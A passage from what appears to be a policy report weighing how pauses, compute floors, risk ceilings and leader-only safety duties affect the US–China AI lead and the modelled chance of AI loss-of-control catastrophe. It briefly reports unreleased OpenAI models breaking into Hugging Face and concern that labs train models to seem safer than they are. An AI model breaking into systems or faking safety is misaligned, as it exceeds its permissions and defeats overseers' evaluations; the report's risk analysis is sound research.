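| Qwen3-235B, Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 | 140.8 |
| GPT-5, OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5, Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

Less than six months after GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it with about an eleventh of the compute. Alibaba's Qwen model used as much compute as an open model OpenAI released the following month, and scored five points higher. At first sight, these results suggest that Chinese labs have better methods and could do well on their own.

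The figures can't establish that. If a lab distilled an American model, its total leaves out the computing power used to build the American model. Public tests may overstate how capable Chinese models are. The uncertainty ranges for Qwen and gpt-oss overlap, and OpenAI kept its best methods for its closed models. Alexander argues that Chinese models are no more efficient than American ones and that most claims that they are come from miscounting chips. Anthropic adds that labs need computing power to discover better methods, so a lab with fewer chips can run fewer experiments.

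Arbel and Tokson are less sure that the chip shortage will hold Chinese labs back. They argue that the American lead used to depend on computing power and that o1 shifted the competition towards algorithms, where Chinese labs could innovate as well as follow. The speed of DeepSeek's response partly supports their argument, although DeepSeek was still pursuing something OpenAI had shown to be possible.

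### Whether slowing American labs would slow Chinese ones

AI Futures Project argues that a domestic slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms and models to steal. It adds that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. That depends on the government noticing in time, which is difficult when estimates of the gap range from four to nine months.

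ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion but distinguishes two policies. Limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research would substantially reduce the United States' lead, though probably not eliminate it. The loss would be smaller than the cut in computing power suggests, since each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before. If labs only delayed public release and kept improving their models internally, the real gap might stay the same or widen. For example, if learning from American models puts Chinese labs six months ahead of where they would otherwise be, and American labs hold their models for six months longer, Chinese labs lose about six months of fresh models to learn from.

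ChinaTalk doesn't count a release delay as pacing, and a delay protects the lead only if labs can prevent theft of their unreleased models. But a government could combine a delay with a cap, and the delay might restore some of the national lead lost to the cap.

The opposing view is that any slowdown helps China. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counted. Vice President JD Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", according to Arbel and Tokson. Both statements assume that Chinese labs would keep their pace if American labs slowed down. A better argument for the same conclusion is that China could put more people, chips and money into original research once it had less to copy. Gan's calculations leave out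 this response, and estimates of how much Chinese labs draw on American labs today can't rule it out.

Events in autumn 2026 partly test how much foreign labs draw on the leader. Washington tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in other Asian countries, and Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation. Zhipu then reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips, and DeepSeek reportedly had trouble because American companies now hide more of their models' reasoning. Tom's Hardware links these changes to its estimate that a gap of three to six months could grow to nine.

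This suggests that Chinese labs rely on American technology, but it doesn't show that a cap would slow them down. Access to chips and access to distillation tightened at about the same time, and only distillation is a form of diffusion. Chips support a lab's own research, and a cap on American labs wouldn't reduce China's supply of them. American models had also improved, and the index that Tom's Hardware uses to show the gap had just changed its method.

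### Alexander's arithmetic and its limits

Alexander argues that ordinary safety rules cost too little to affect the competition with China. The laws he considers require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test for dangerous capabilities, report serious results and protect whistleblowers. He estimates that tests would cost a company about $25 million, or roughly a thousandth of the cost of training a next-generation model. People at AI labs told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1%. He adds another 1% for outside audits and tracking where chips are.

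With 2% less compute, a country that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could train one about 9.8 times as large. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. At that rate, losing 2% of compute shortens the lead by three to six days.

Alexander also considers whether he has underestimated the burden. If ten rules each added 10% to costs, together they would multiply costs by about 2.6. The advantage would fall from tenfold to 3.9-fold, a loss of five to ten months at the same rate. He accepts that burdens of this size could decide a close race, but he thinks the rules under discussion are far less burdensome. He suggests some could even help the United States. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased weights, which could make it harder for Chinese spies to steal them.

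The calculation doesn't apply to a cap that stops progress. A safety test makes each training run slightly more expensive, but the lab can still use its chips to stay ahead. Once a lab reaches a cap, it isn't allowed to use its extra chips to train a more capable model. How much of its lead it loses then depends on how long the cap lasts and how fast foreign labs advance, and even a tenfold advantage in chips can't reduce that loss until the cap is lifted.

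A compute floor is somewhere between a safety rule and a full stop. In AI Futures Project's example, the floor leaves 5% of computing power for capability research. If American labs would otherwise use half, as Gan assumes, their research computing falls to a tenth of what it would have been. If Chinese labs keep using half of their own computing power, that eliminates Alexander's tenfold advantage. With 80,000 Hours' ratio of 16, American labs would have 1.6 times as much research computing as Chinese ones. American labs would still start ahead and probably have better AI tools, but they could no longer count on using more computing power for research than their rivals.

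Alexander doesn't claim otherwise. He discusses a complete pause separately and notes that most of its supporters want China to join. His argument does show that a government can require tests, reports and audits without giving up much of its country's lead.

### Export controls and the value of a lead

Export controls could widen a country's lead, giving it more room to cap its own labs. Anthropic wants the government to act against smuggling, close the loophole for foreign data centres, restrict chipmaking equipment further and make clear that distilling American models without permission is illegal. It argues that these measures support each other, because a lab needs a minimum amount of computing power to distill a model effectively. A cap would make the controls more important, since it would restrain American labs while leaving Chinese labs free to use whatever chips they could get.

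Anthropic has a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competitors, whatever the effect on safety, especially as it prepares to sell shares to the public. Chinese models compete with its own, often at much lower prices. *La IA china acorta distancias* (El Financiero, 2026) describes a Bloomberg Businessweek test, which several models passed, in which building a shopping site cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5 and $11.91 with Kimi K3. One start-up cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by switching most of its work to a MiniMax model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) finds that the latest Chinese models can do many of the coding tasks that had raised Anthropic's annual revenue above $65 billion.

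Anthropic's commercial interest in export controls doesn't make its argument for them wrong. Alexander also considers the controls far more important to the American lead than any safety law, and executives at Chinese labs have complained about the shortage of chips. Nvidia, which lobbies for permission to sell more advanced chips to China, has at least as strong a commercial interest on the other side. Anthropic's figure of a 12 to 24 month lead needs more caution, because it is an interested party's forecast of what these policies could achieve.

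A larger lead might not make Washington more willing to use it for pacing, since the people Qian asked there had no clear idea of how large a lead would be enough. She also notes that the usual proposals for widening the lead include speeding up American AI, even by having AI systems improve themselves. A government that followed those proposals would be speeding up AI to prepare for pacing it.

Arbel and Tokson question whether there is an AI race, because they see no finish line and rivals soon copy each advance. On their account, a leader that moves faster can speed up its competitors too, rather than widen its lead. They accept that an American lead is useful, but they value it about as much as a lead in any other competitive industry and don't think it justifies giving up ordinary regulation.

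If they are right, a cap would do less harm than its opponents fear, because Chinese labs would have less to copy and a few months' lead would matter less. The main difficulty for their view is that the first country to build self-improving AI might pull ahead so fast that its rivals could no longer catch up by copying. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because technologies usually show diminishing returns and because chips and electricity would limit growth. The Chinese government may doubt it too. Alexander describes a Chinese strategy of staying one or two years behind in models while putting AI into factories, robots and weapons faster than the United States does. A government with that strategy would have little reason to rush past American labs while their progress was paused, but it could change course if it came to believe that the first country to build self-improving AI would keep its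 lead permanently.

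## When a uniform cap raises or lowers total risk

A lead over foreign labs is only a means to safety. A loss of control over a Chinese system could harm Americans as badly as a loss of control over an American one, so the total risk that matters is the chance of a catastrophe anywhere. A domestic cap can make American labs safer and still raise total risk if it leaves a foreign lab racing beside them at a dangerous level of capability.

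In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan estimates total risk under several kinds of cap while a foreign follower continues at full speed. The model covers the same 18-month takeoff period as before and treats all the labs in the leading country as one, so it leaves out the race among them.

### How the danger builds up

In this model, catastrophe means losing control over AI. As in the formula for a risk ceiling, the danger comes from running a capable system and from advancing to a stronger one, and safety knowledge reduces both. The danger from running a system grows with every month it is in use. The danger from advancing depends on how far capability rises, not how fast.

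A lab that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months there. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, also by Gan, shows what happens if the lab has no safety knowledge at all. Its accumulated danger over the takeoff is then

H = ∫ h(F)·t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

where F is capability, t′(F) is the number of months the lab spends per unit of capability, and h and k are the dangers of running a system and of advancing to a stronger one. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A steady slowdown increases the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so it reduces risk only if the lab learns enough about safety in the extra time.

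As in Gan's study of domestic labs, the leader's risk at full speed is 75%, which corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Three quarters of this danger falls in the last three months, when a full-speed lab crosses the upper half of the capability range. The follower faces the same dangers once its systems can automate programming, but Gan assumes it learns about safety half as fast as the leader.

### The instruments compared

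The figures below assume that all danger ends in both countries when the first completes the takeoff. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Rule in the leading country | Total chance of catastrophe | Caused by the leader | Caused by the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full-speed race) | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| 12-month pause, with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% |
| 12-month pause, all computing power to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% |
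| Compute floor: 5% capability research, 25% safety | 41% | 11% | 31% |
| Stricter compute floor: 0.85% capability research, 25% safety | 67% | 4% | 64% |
| Safety floor: 25% safety, capability research unchanged | 57% | 41% | 16% |
| R&D-model lag | 87% | 51% | 36% |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% |

A one-year pause lowers total risk most if the computing power it frees goes to safety research. If it all goes to customers instead, total risk falls by only nine points and the follower overtakes the leader. AI Futures Project's proposed pause would give the computing power to customers, although the group would like to include safety research if possible.

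The better pause uses up the whole national margin, because the follower catches up just as the leader restarts. A compute floor leaves more room for error, but a stricter floor isn't always safer. If the leader cuts capability research to 0.85% of its computing power, about the minimum needed to stay ahead, its takeoff lasts 47 months, and the follower has dangerous systems of its own for much of that time.

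The safety floor takes computing power from customers rather than from capability research, so the leader keeps its full lead. It reduces total risk by about three fifths as much as the 5% compute floor does. A government could therefore lower total risk even if it refuses to slow its labs at all.

If the follower joined the pause, a one-year pause would leave a 27% chance of catastrophe, only slightly less than the 29% if the leader paused alone. An agreement helps by allowing a longer pause, and two years would lower the chance to 7%.

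The pause's good result is partly built into the model. AI Futures Project suggested, as an example, that risk ceilings might cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan treated this as the effect of a 12-month pause, then calculated how productive safety research would have to be to achieve it. The model therefore isn't independent evidence that a pause works. It can only be used to compare other rules with a pause, assuming safety research is that productive.

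### Why slowing late can backfire

When the model has no follower, the R&D-model lag cuts the leader's risk from 75% to 68%, and the risk ceiling cuts it to 65%. Once a follower is included, total risk under either rule is higher than in an unrestricted race.

The reason is that the ceiling and the lag both slow the leader mainly near the end. A full-speed lab doesn't reach Gan's ceiling until month 13, so the ceiling has no effect before then. The lag holds research back most when capability has recently risen fastest, which also happens late. The follower keeps catching up while the leader slows, so two countries then have highly capable systems at the same time, and the second has less safety knowledge. A compute floor slows the leader from the first day, so more of the delay comes while both sides' systems are still fairly weak.

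The 97% figure also depends on how the lab complies. In the simulation, the lab runs at full speed until it reaches the ceiling, then slows down just enough to stay there. A lab that knew the ceiling was coming could prepare for it. Gan tests such a policy without a follower. The lab spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total and the rest can go to safety research.

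This policy meets the same ceiling and leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe, but customers get no service for 30 months. A version that keeps some service leaves an 8% chance. The results suggest that the problem is waiting to reach the ceiling before learning about safety, rather than limiting risk itself.

Another reason AI Futures Project is more hopeful about risk ceilings is that assessors could give a lab credit for withdrawing a misaligned system or choosing a safer but less efficient design. In the simulation, the lab can only slow down and do more safety research.

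### If the first arrival doesn't end the danger

The comparison assumes that the country that finishes first removes the danger everywhere. In the study of domestic labs, Gan suggests that the winner's own danger might end because its AI, if still under control, could help to align later systems. To end the danger from a foreign programme, the leader would need the means to stop a rival power's AI programme and the will to use them. *Agreements Have a Clock* suggests a "defensive intervention", and Gan describes the assumption there as a substantive one that doesn't follow from the model.

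If both countries' takeoffs run to completion instead, the chance of catastrophe is 99% with the race and 94% with the one-year pause. The pause mainly protects the leader's own systems.

The ranking of the rules also changes. A safety floor is now no better than the race, with a 99% risk, while the 5% compute floor reduces the risk to 86%. The stricter floor has the lowest risk of any rule, 67%, because it also slows the follower and gives it time to do its own safety research. A government that doubted it could end the danger by finishing first would therefore have more reason to choose a long slowdown.

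The follower's safety knowledge matters even more. The next table gives the total chance of catastrophe when both takeoffs run to completion, for three assumptions about what the follower learns. The compute floor here allows 7.7% for capability research and, as before, 25% for safety.

| Rule in the leading country | Follower learns half as fast as the leader | Follower learns as fast as the leader | Follower learns half as fast, but adopts half of the leader's safety progress |
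|---|---|---|---|
| None (full-speed race) | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, with safety research | 94% | 62% | 47% |
| Compute floor | 90% | 51% | 35% |

Sharing safety findings with the follower halves the risk that remains after a pause and reduces it by more under a compute floor. This is a strong argument for making labs publish their safety research, even though foreign competitors will read it.

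These figures come from a model in which published safety findings never make the follower faster, but in practice some might. AI Futures Project proposes letting labs withhold code that reveals an AI model's architecture, which could reduce this problem. The follower also has to choose to use the findings, and no evidence supports the assumption that it adopts half of them.

### If safety research achieves little

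Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, so Gan tries different values for a leader with no follower, with the risk at full speed fixed at 75%. Every rule uses a year of lead except the safety floor, which uses none. The table gives the change in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points.

| Rule | Productivity as assumed | Half as productive | A quarter as productive |
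|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floor | −58.6 | −34.7 | −15.3 |
| Pause with safety research | −54.8 | −35.0 | −20.8 |
| Pause, all computing power to customers | −12.3 | −8.2 | −6.4 |
| Safety floor | −29.1 | −14.9 | −7.4 |
| R&D-model lag | −6.8 | +6.4 | +12.1 |
| Risk ceiling | −10.5 | +20.8 | +24.5 |

When research is weak, the pause and the floors still help, but much less. The lag and the risk ceiling now increase the leader's own risk, even without counting the follower's. They add months late in the takeoff, when running the systems is most dangerous, and the lab learns too little in those months to offset the added danger.

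These figures assume that the government loosens the risk ceiling when safety research is less productive, so that the delay still uses up one year of the lead. If the government kept the ceiling fixed, the delay would grow to 25 months at half the assumed productivity and 52 months at a quarter. Below 57% of the assumed productivity, no policy can meet that fixed ceiling and also keep the delay within a year. A regulator therefore can't promise both a strict limit on risk and a lasting lead without knowing how productive safety research is.

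If safety research achieved nothing, a compute floor would add 5.4 points to the leader's risk. An early pause would still remove 4.7 points, because computing power grows during the pause and the lab then passes through the dangerous levels faster. A pause beginning after month 12.8 would raise the risk.

An early pause without any learning is of doubtful benefit, because it helps only if a fast advance is no more dangerous than a slow one of the same size. Gan cites work by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner on the possibility that danger rises more than proportionally with speed. AI Futures Project has a similar worry about international pauses, since computing power left unused during one could cause a very fast takeoff when it ends.

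### If the 75% baseline is too high

Many people would put the risk at full speed well below 75%. Gan cites a 2022 estimate by the forecasting group Samotsvety of a 25% chance of AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. These don't measure quite the same thing as the risk over one takeoff, but they suggest 75% is near the top of the plausible range.

Gan calculates that with a baseline of 25%, the race between the two countries leaves a 28% chance of catastrophe instead of 80%. The paper doesn't give totals for the other rules at this baseline, but they can be estimated by assuming that every danger shrinks in the same proportion. The year's pause would then leave about 7%, the 5% compute floor about 10%, and the safety floor about 16%. The risk ceiling would still leave about 50% if the government tightened it to match.

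A lower baseline therefore reduces the benefit of the rules without changing their ranking. The pause removes 51 percentage points of risk at the 75% baseline, about 21 points at 25%, and between four and five at 5%. At the 5% baseline, the cost to customers and the chance of losing the lead could more easily outweigh the benefit.

### When to spend the lead

For a lab that will later resume its original path, Gan calculates the value of a month's delay as

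v = m·A − w

where m is the safety knowledge the lab gains in that month, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the danger of running its present system for another month. At the start of the takeoff, m is 0.086, A is 1.39 and w is only 0.002, so a month's delay removes about 0.117 of accumulated danger. Later in the takeoff, less danger lies ahead and standing still becomes riskier. With safety research at its usual rate, v turns negative just before month 16 of 18, and a lab that stops after that does more harm than good.

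AI Futures Project instead cares most about slowing down late, when going too fast is most dangerous and smarter AI systems can help with alignment. Gan tests part of this argument with a 12-month pause and no follower. Even if safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff, the best time to begin the pause is still the start. If half of what the lab learns early is useless for the strongest systems, the best time moves only to month 2. If both are true, it moves to month 9, and the pause leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe instead of 30%.

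The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether early safety knowledge still works on much stronger systems. Amodei's comparison of the 2023 models with bacteria suggests that it may not, which favours slowing down later. Weak security favours slowing down early. AI Futures Project accepts that more time at lower levels of capability may be better if competitors can steal or distill the leader's systems.

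A slower takeoff also favours pausing later. If the takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed, the best pause for a leader with a racing follower begins around month 15 and leaves a 49% chance of catastrophe, compared with 87% in a race. Growing computing power is probably much of the reason, because it lets a lab make up for an early pause. By Gan's formula, a year's pause at the start delays the end of an 18-month takeoff by 5.2 months and that of a 36-month takeoff by two months. Gan calls 36 months a slow case, although the forecasts cited for this period give at least a 10% chance that it lasts more than three and a half years. The paper doesn't compare the other rules for a 36-month takeoff.

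The earliest pause in these calculations starts when AI can automate programming. Members of AI Futures Project give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for that milestone. They are confident that the government should slow development sharply at about that point, but they disagree about whether it should do so now. They warn that labs may have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees that this one has arrived. A government that waits for certainty could miss the months when a pause would help most, which is a reason to have auditors and a legal power to slow development ready beforehand.

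All these totals include only the risk of losing control over AI. Which country finishes first affects them only if it changes that risk. A government that considers Chinese dominance a catastrophe in itself would have to add the risk of it. It might then prefer a compute floor, which keeps the follower some months behind, to a year's pause that lets the follower catch up.

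## Safety duties that fall only on the leading lab

A government could also impose extra safety obligations only on the leading lab. These would start when a lab takes the lead and end when another lab overtakes it. Neither AI Futures Project nor IFP proposes such a rule, but both describe obligations that a government could apply this way.

A duty tied to a level of capability works differently, because it applies to every lab that reaches that level. Suppose each new step in capability takes six months to build, lab B is one step behind lab A in the same country, and the rule adds three months to every step beyond A's present system. A needs nine months for its next step, and B will need nine months for the same step when it gets there. B still reaches every level six months after A, as it would have without the rule. If the duty binds only A, B avoids the extra three months and the lag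 shrinks.

### What the duty could require

The government could require the leading lab to devote a minimum share of its computing power to safety research. AI Futures Project wants the government to try a minimum of 5–20%, and would let a company meet it by donating computing power to outside safety non-profits. Donation makes it harder for the leader to pass off capability research as safety work, although the non-profits might need access to the leader's best models to study the newest dangers.

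The leading lab might also have to admit outside evaluators. IFP wants CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to place its own staff inside frontier companies, and AI Futures Project proposes vetting auditors and settling their terms of access in advance. If evaluators had to negotiate access with each new leader, that lab might lose the lead before they arrived. In practice, they would need standing access to every lab that could take the lead.

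Requiring stronger security from the leading lab makes sense because its weights are the most valuable to a thief. But if only the leader protects its weights, a thief can steal the second lab's instead. At the median margin between the top two domestic labs, the stolen system would be only about seven weeks behind the best one.

The law could also require the leader to publish its safety findings. IFP would limit such requirements to information about how companies manage risk, and let companies decide whether to publish technical findings about AI progress. A follower can copy safety practices from reports on risk management without learning how to build a better model.

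| Duty on the leader | Effect on its research speed | Effect on followers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety computing taken from research | Slower | None directly |
| Safety computing taken from customer services | None at first | They may gain customers |
| Evaluators inside the lab | None, unless the lab has to wait for their approval | None |
| Stronger security | Slightly slower if researchers lose easy access to the weights | Less to steal |
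| Publication of safety findings | Little | More to learn from |

Stronger security is the only one of these duties that protects the leader's margin. Diverting computing power from research reduces the margin, and publishing findings may reduce it indirectly if they also help with capabilities.

### A worked example

Suppose a duty adds three months to each of A's steps and nothing to B's. A then takes nine months a step and B takes six. Counting part-finished steps from A's present system, they progress as follows:

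| Month | A's position | B's position | B's distance behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 step |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 18 | 2 | 2 | Level |

A regulator who looked only at finished systems would find the two labs tied for nine of the 18 months. B first matches A at month 6, A retakes the lead at month 9 when it finishes its next system, and B matches it again at month 12. They remain tied until month 18, when both finish the same step.

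If each step takes b months, the duty adds d months to each of the leader's steps, and the follower starts g steps behind, the follower catches up after g·b·(b + d)/d months. The table shows the results for a six-month lead and for the recent median lead of 47 days.

| Months added to each of the leader's steps | Follower draws level from six months behind | Follower draws level from 47 days behind |
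|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | Never |
| 1 | 42 months | 10.8 months |
| 3 | 18 months | 4.6 months |
| 6 | 12 months | 3.1 months |

By month 18, A has twice spent three months on the duty, using up its original six-month lead. A heavier duty uses up the lead sooner. With a margin of 47 days, a duty that slows only the leader therefore allows at most about seven weeks of safety work before the follower catches up, whereas a cap on every domestic lab can use the whole national margin.

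What happens next depends on how the rule treats ties. If a tie frees both labs, both continue at full speed and neither has to do the safety work. If a tie binds both, the duty becomes a common rate limit of nine months a step. If the duty passes back and forth as the labs trade the lead, each has it half the time and averages 7.2 months a step. The country's best systems then improve at five-sixths of full speed, and a foreign lab whose own speed doesn't change gains two months a year.

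The leading lab keeps its margin if it meets the duty with computing power taken from customer services. In Gan's model of racing labs, each lab uses half its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. If A, the leader, raised its safety share to 25% by cutting only the customer share, it would have 44% less computing power to serve customers, but each step would still take six months and B would never catch up. A safety floor of this kind also reduced total risk in Gan's simulation with a foreign follower.

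If A took the same computing power from research instead, it would lose two fifths of its research computing. Each step would then take 7.7 months under Gan's square-root rule, and B would catch up after about 27 months.

Lost revenue could still slow A later, because revenue pays for chips. If A had a fifth less computing power as a result, its research would be about 11% slower. B would then need almost five years to catch up, or less if A's former customers moved to B and their revenue paid for more chips for B.

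### How a lab could avoid the duty

A duty that applies only to the leading lab gives labs a reason not to lead, or at least not to appear to lead. A lab could keep its best model for internal use, including research, and sell a weaker one. Fudenberg and Koh found that a firm able to hide a model can build up a lead before its rivals notice. IFP wants companies to publish how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones, but it would not compel them to. Since labs earn money from the models they release, they would probably delay a release by weeks rather than hide a model for years.

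A follower might also stay just behind the leader. In the example, B can work at six months a step until it is almost level with A, but if it overtakes A, it takes on the extra three months. If B stays behind, it has to move at A's pace of nine months a step, and the country gets something close to a common rate limit without imposing one. This helps safety only if B really slows down. It could instead finish its next model in secret and pass A later.

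A company might put its most capable model in a legally separate firm. The regulator would have to count firms under common control as one lab, and would still have to decide whether looser ties, such as large investments, also count.

Even honest labs could disagree about who leads. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap so much that either company could have denied being the leader. If one lab led in coding and another in hacking, each could argue for the measure that ranked the other first.

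### Banks that trim their scores

Bank regulation provides evidence of how companies respond to a duty that depends on their position relative to competitors. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators began to require extra capital from global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the whole financial system. Capital is the money that absorbs a bank's losses.

A bank's score is roughly its average share of world activity across 12 measures, expressed in hundredths of a percent. A score of 130 brings a surcharge of 1% of the bank's risk-weighted assets, and every further 100 points adds at least half a percentage point. The European Central Bank (2023) points out that these jumps give banks a motive to lower their scores.

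Ten of the 12 measures use figures from a single day, the end of the bank's financial year. A bank that would normally score 145 can cut back enough to score 125 on that day, avoid the surcharge, and expand again in January. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, estimated the scores of large EU banks at other times of the year. Systemically important banks reduced their scores by nearly 20 points on average at year-end, about 12 points more than other banks in the assessment, and banks with less spare capital reduced theirs more. Up to 13 banks benefited in at least one year, three of them by staying off the list.

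Banks also shrink at year-end for other reasons, such as taxes and holidays. To isolate the effect of the surcharge, Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, followed 70 banks from 2010 to 2022. Banks close to a threshold behaved much like the others before the surcharge began, but afterwards cut their derivatives significantly more at year-end. The paper attributes about half of the total year-end fall, or contracts with a face value of some €30 trillion, to the surcharge.

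The largest American banks dispute this. *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing*, published by their association, the Financial Services Forum, found no clear case of systematic trimming in American data from 2018 to 2023. Naylor's study is stronger evidence because it covers more banks and includes years before the surcharge, but it doesn't show that every bank trims.

Scores are shares of a total, so when one bank lowers its score, the others' scores rise and they have more reason to lower theirs too. Hiding a model could have a sharper effect, because if the leading lab concealed its best system, the second lab would appear to lead and would take on the whole duty.

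Regulators have been slow to fix the problem. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, called the practice unacceptable in 2018, according to Naylor and colleagues, but still used year-end data in its 2025 assessment. In March 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) proposed using averages of daily or monthly figures for American banks. The ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026) reported that the proposal would also raise the surcharge in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5. A bank would then gain less by falling just below a threshold. Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reported that the change was still not final at the start of December, though bank executives expected it soon.

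A regulator could copy the smaller steps by giving a lab slightly behind the leader a lighter safety duty instead of none. Averaging would be harder to copy. Banks can report their positions every day, but a lab's capability changes when it finishes a model, and only evaluators already inside the lab would know when that happened.

The surcharge also shows how hard a few companies may fight a rule that falls mainly on them. The eight American banks it applies to had campaigned for years to loosen capital rules. *US regulators soften bank capital rules, freeing billions for lending and buybacks* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who opposed the new proposal, expected it to save the banks about $60 billion in capital. According to Portfolio, the banks also asked the Federal Reserve to change the calculation further to make them appear smaller relative to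 the economy. A leading lab would have a similar reason to contest how a regulator measured capability.

Regulators want the surcharge to discourage banks from becoming more important to the financial system, so a bank that shrinks for the whole year has done what they wanted. A safety duty on the leading lab differs in an important way, because if a careful lab falls back to escape it, a less careful one may take the lead.

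### The EU's gatekeepers

The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 puts special duties on "gatekeepers", large online platforms that other businesses need in order to reach customers. The act presumes that a platform is a gatekeeper if its owner is large enough and it has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years.

The Act deals with some of the ways a lab might avoid a duty. Article 13 forbids companies from splitting up their services to get below the thresholds. Companies can present evidence that they should not count as gatekeepers, and they can challenge the decision in court. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, argued that it was a challenger to the established platforms, but the EU's General Court rejected its case in 2024.

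These procedures would be too slow for AI. A company has two months to report that it has crossed the thresholds, the European Commission has 45 working days to decide, and the company then has six months to comply. The total is about ten months, far longer than a typical domestic lead. A longer designation could also put the leading lab behind its competitors. If a duty slowed the lab to two-thirds speed for a full year, it would lose four months of progress, turning a 47-day lead into a deficit of about two and a half months.

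The gatekeeper duties also have nearly the opposite aim. The EU wants to make it easier for competitors to challenge the largest platforms, so a smaller lead is a sign of success. The Act can bind several gatekeepers at once, so the Commission does not have to decide which one leads.

### When a rule on one party lowers safety

A duty on one company can change how much others spend on safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two firms, a builder that creates a general AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. They share the revenue, which in the simplest version depends only on the safety of the finished product.

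Suppose the builder brings safety to a level x at a cost of x², the specialist raises it to y at a cost of (y − x)², and each receives revenue of 2y. Without regulation, each firm adds one unit of safety, so the product reaches safety level 2 and each firm makes a profit of 3.

Suppose a regulator requires the specialist alone to reach at least 1.6. The builder can then skip safety work, because the specialist must bring the product up to 1.6 anyway. Safety falls from 2 to 1.6. The builder's profit rises to 3.2, and the specialist's falls to 0.64. If the regulator instead requires the builder to reach 1.1 and the specialist 2.2, safety rises to 2.2 and both firms make about 3.2. Each gains because the rule guarantees that the other will do its part. This example fixes how the firms divide revenue, whereas in the full model they can bargain over it.

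A leading lab is usually the builder, since other businesses (the specialists) adapt its models. In one of the paper's examples, a rule that applied only to the builder slightly improved safety in all three uses considered. The paper also found that a weak rule that applies only to specialists can backfire, but this isn't a direct argument against a duty that falls only on the leading lab.

The model also doesn't describe rival labs, which build separate products and don't share revenue, but a similar temptation could arise between them. If the leader has to publish its safety research, a follower may do less of its own and rely on findings about the leader's system. The result for rules on both firms suggests that giving followers a lighter duty, instead of none, could partly remedy this.

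### Why the leader's findings could serve everyone

The best argument for a leader-only duty is that the leader encounters new dangers first. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were unreleased, and IFP notes that neither California's nor New York's AI safety law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. If the leader had to report such incidents and let evaluators investigate them, other labs could learn about a danger before they built systems that could do the same thing. Labs could also avoid repeating research that one of them had already done.

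AI Futures Project wants companies to share more about their safety incidents and about whether they have trained models to seem safer than they are. It doubts that any company will start alone, because disclosure goes against the company's competitive interest. A legal duty could get companies to disclose without requiring every lab to do the same research.

At the median margin, the leader would have less than seven weeks to study a new danger and publish its findings before the follower reached the same level. A duty that slows the leader reduces that time further. In the worked example, B is six months behind at the start but only three months behind by month 9. A follower that uses different methods may also face dangers that the leader never saw.

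Followers might also ignore the findings, so a government could require the leader to develop and test safeguards, and require every other lab to adopt them when it reaches the same capability level. The leader would still bear most of the burden, but if adoption added one month to each of B's steps, B would catch up after 31.5 months instead of 18.

### Compensating the leader

Compensating the leading lab could make labs less eager to avoid the lead. IFP suggests that CAISI contract with frontier companies for safety and security work, including subsidies for the computing power their alignment teams use. A government could give the leading lab priority for these contracts.

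Full compensation would be expensive. If OpenAI moved a fifth of its estimated 1.74 million H100 equivalents from customers to safety research, that computing power would be worth about $6 billion a year at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for all of CAISI, and $84 million would cover little more than 1% of that amount.

The form of compensation also matters. If the government gave the leading lab unrestricted computing power, the lab could use it for capability research and cancel the slowdown. A contract to buy services from the lab's existing models would replace lost revenue, although the lab could still spend the money on more chips. Help with security would be harder to divert. IFP wants government agencies to test methods of protecting model weights in a government facility, and the leading lab could be the first to use those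 methods.

If the payment is too small, labs will still try to avoid the duty. If it is too large, it adds to the prize for being first and encourages them to race, and labs that had denied leading might all claim to lead.

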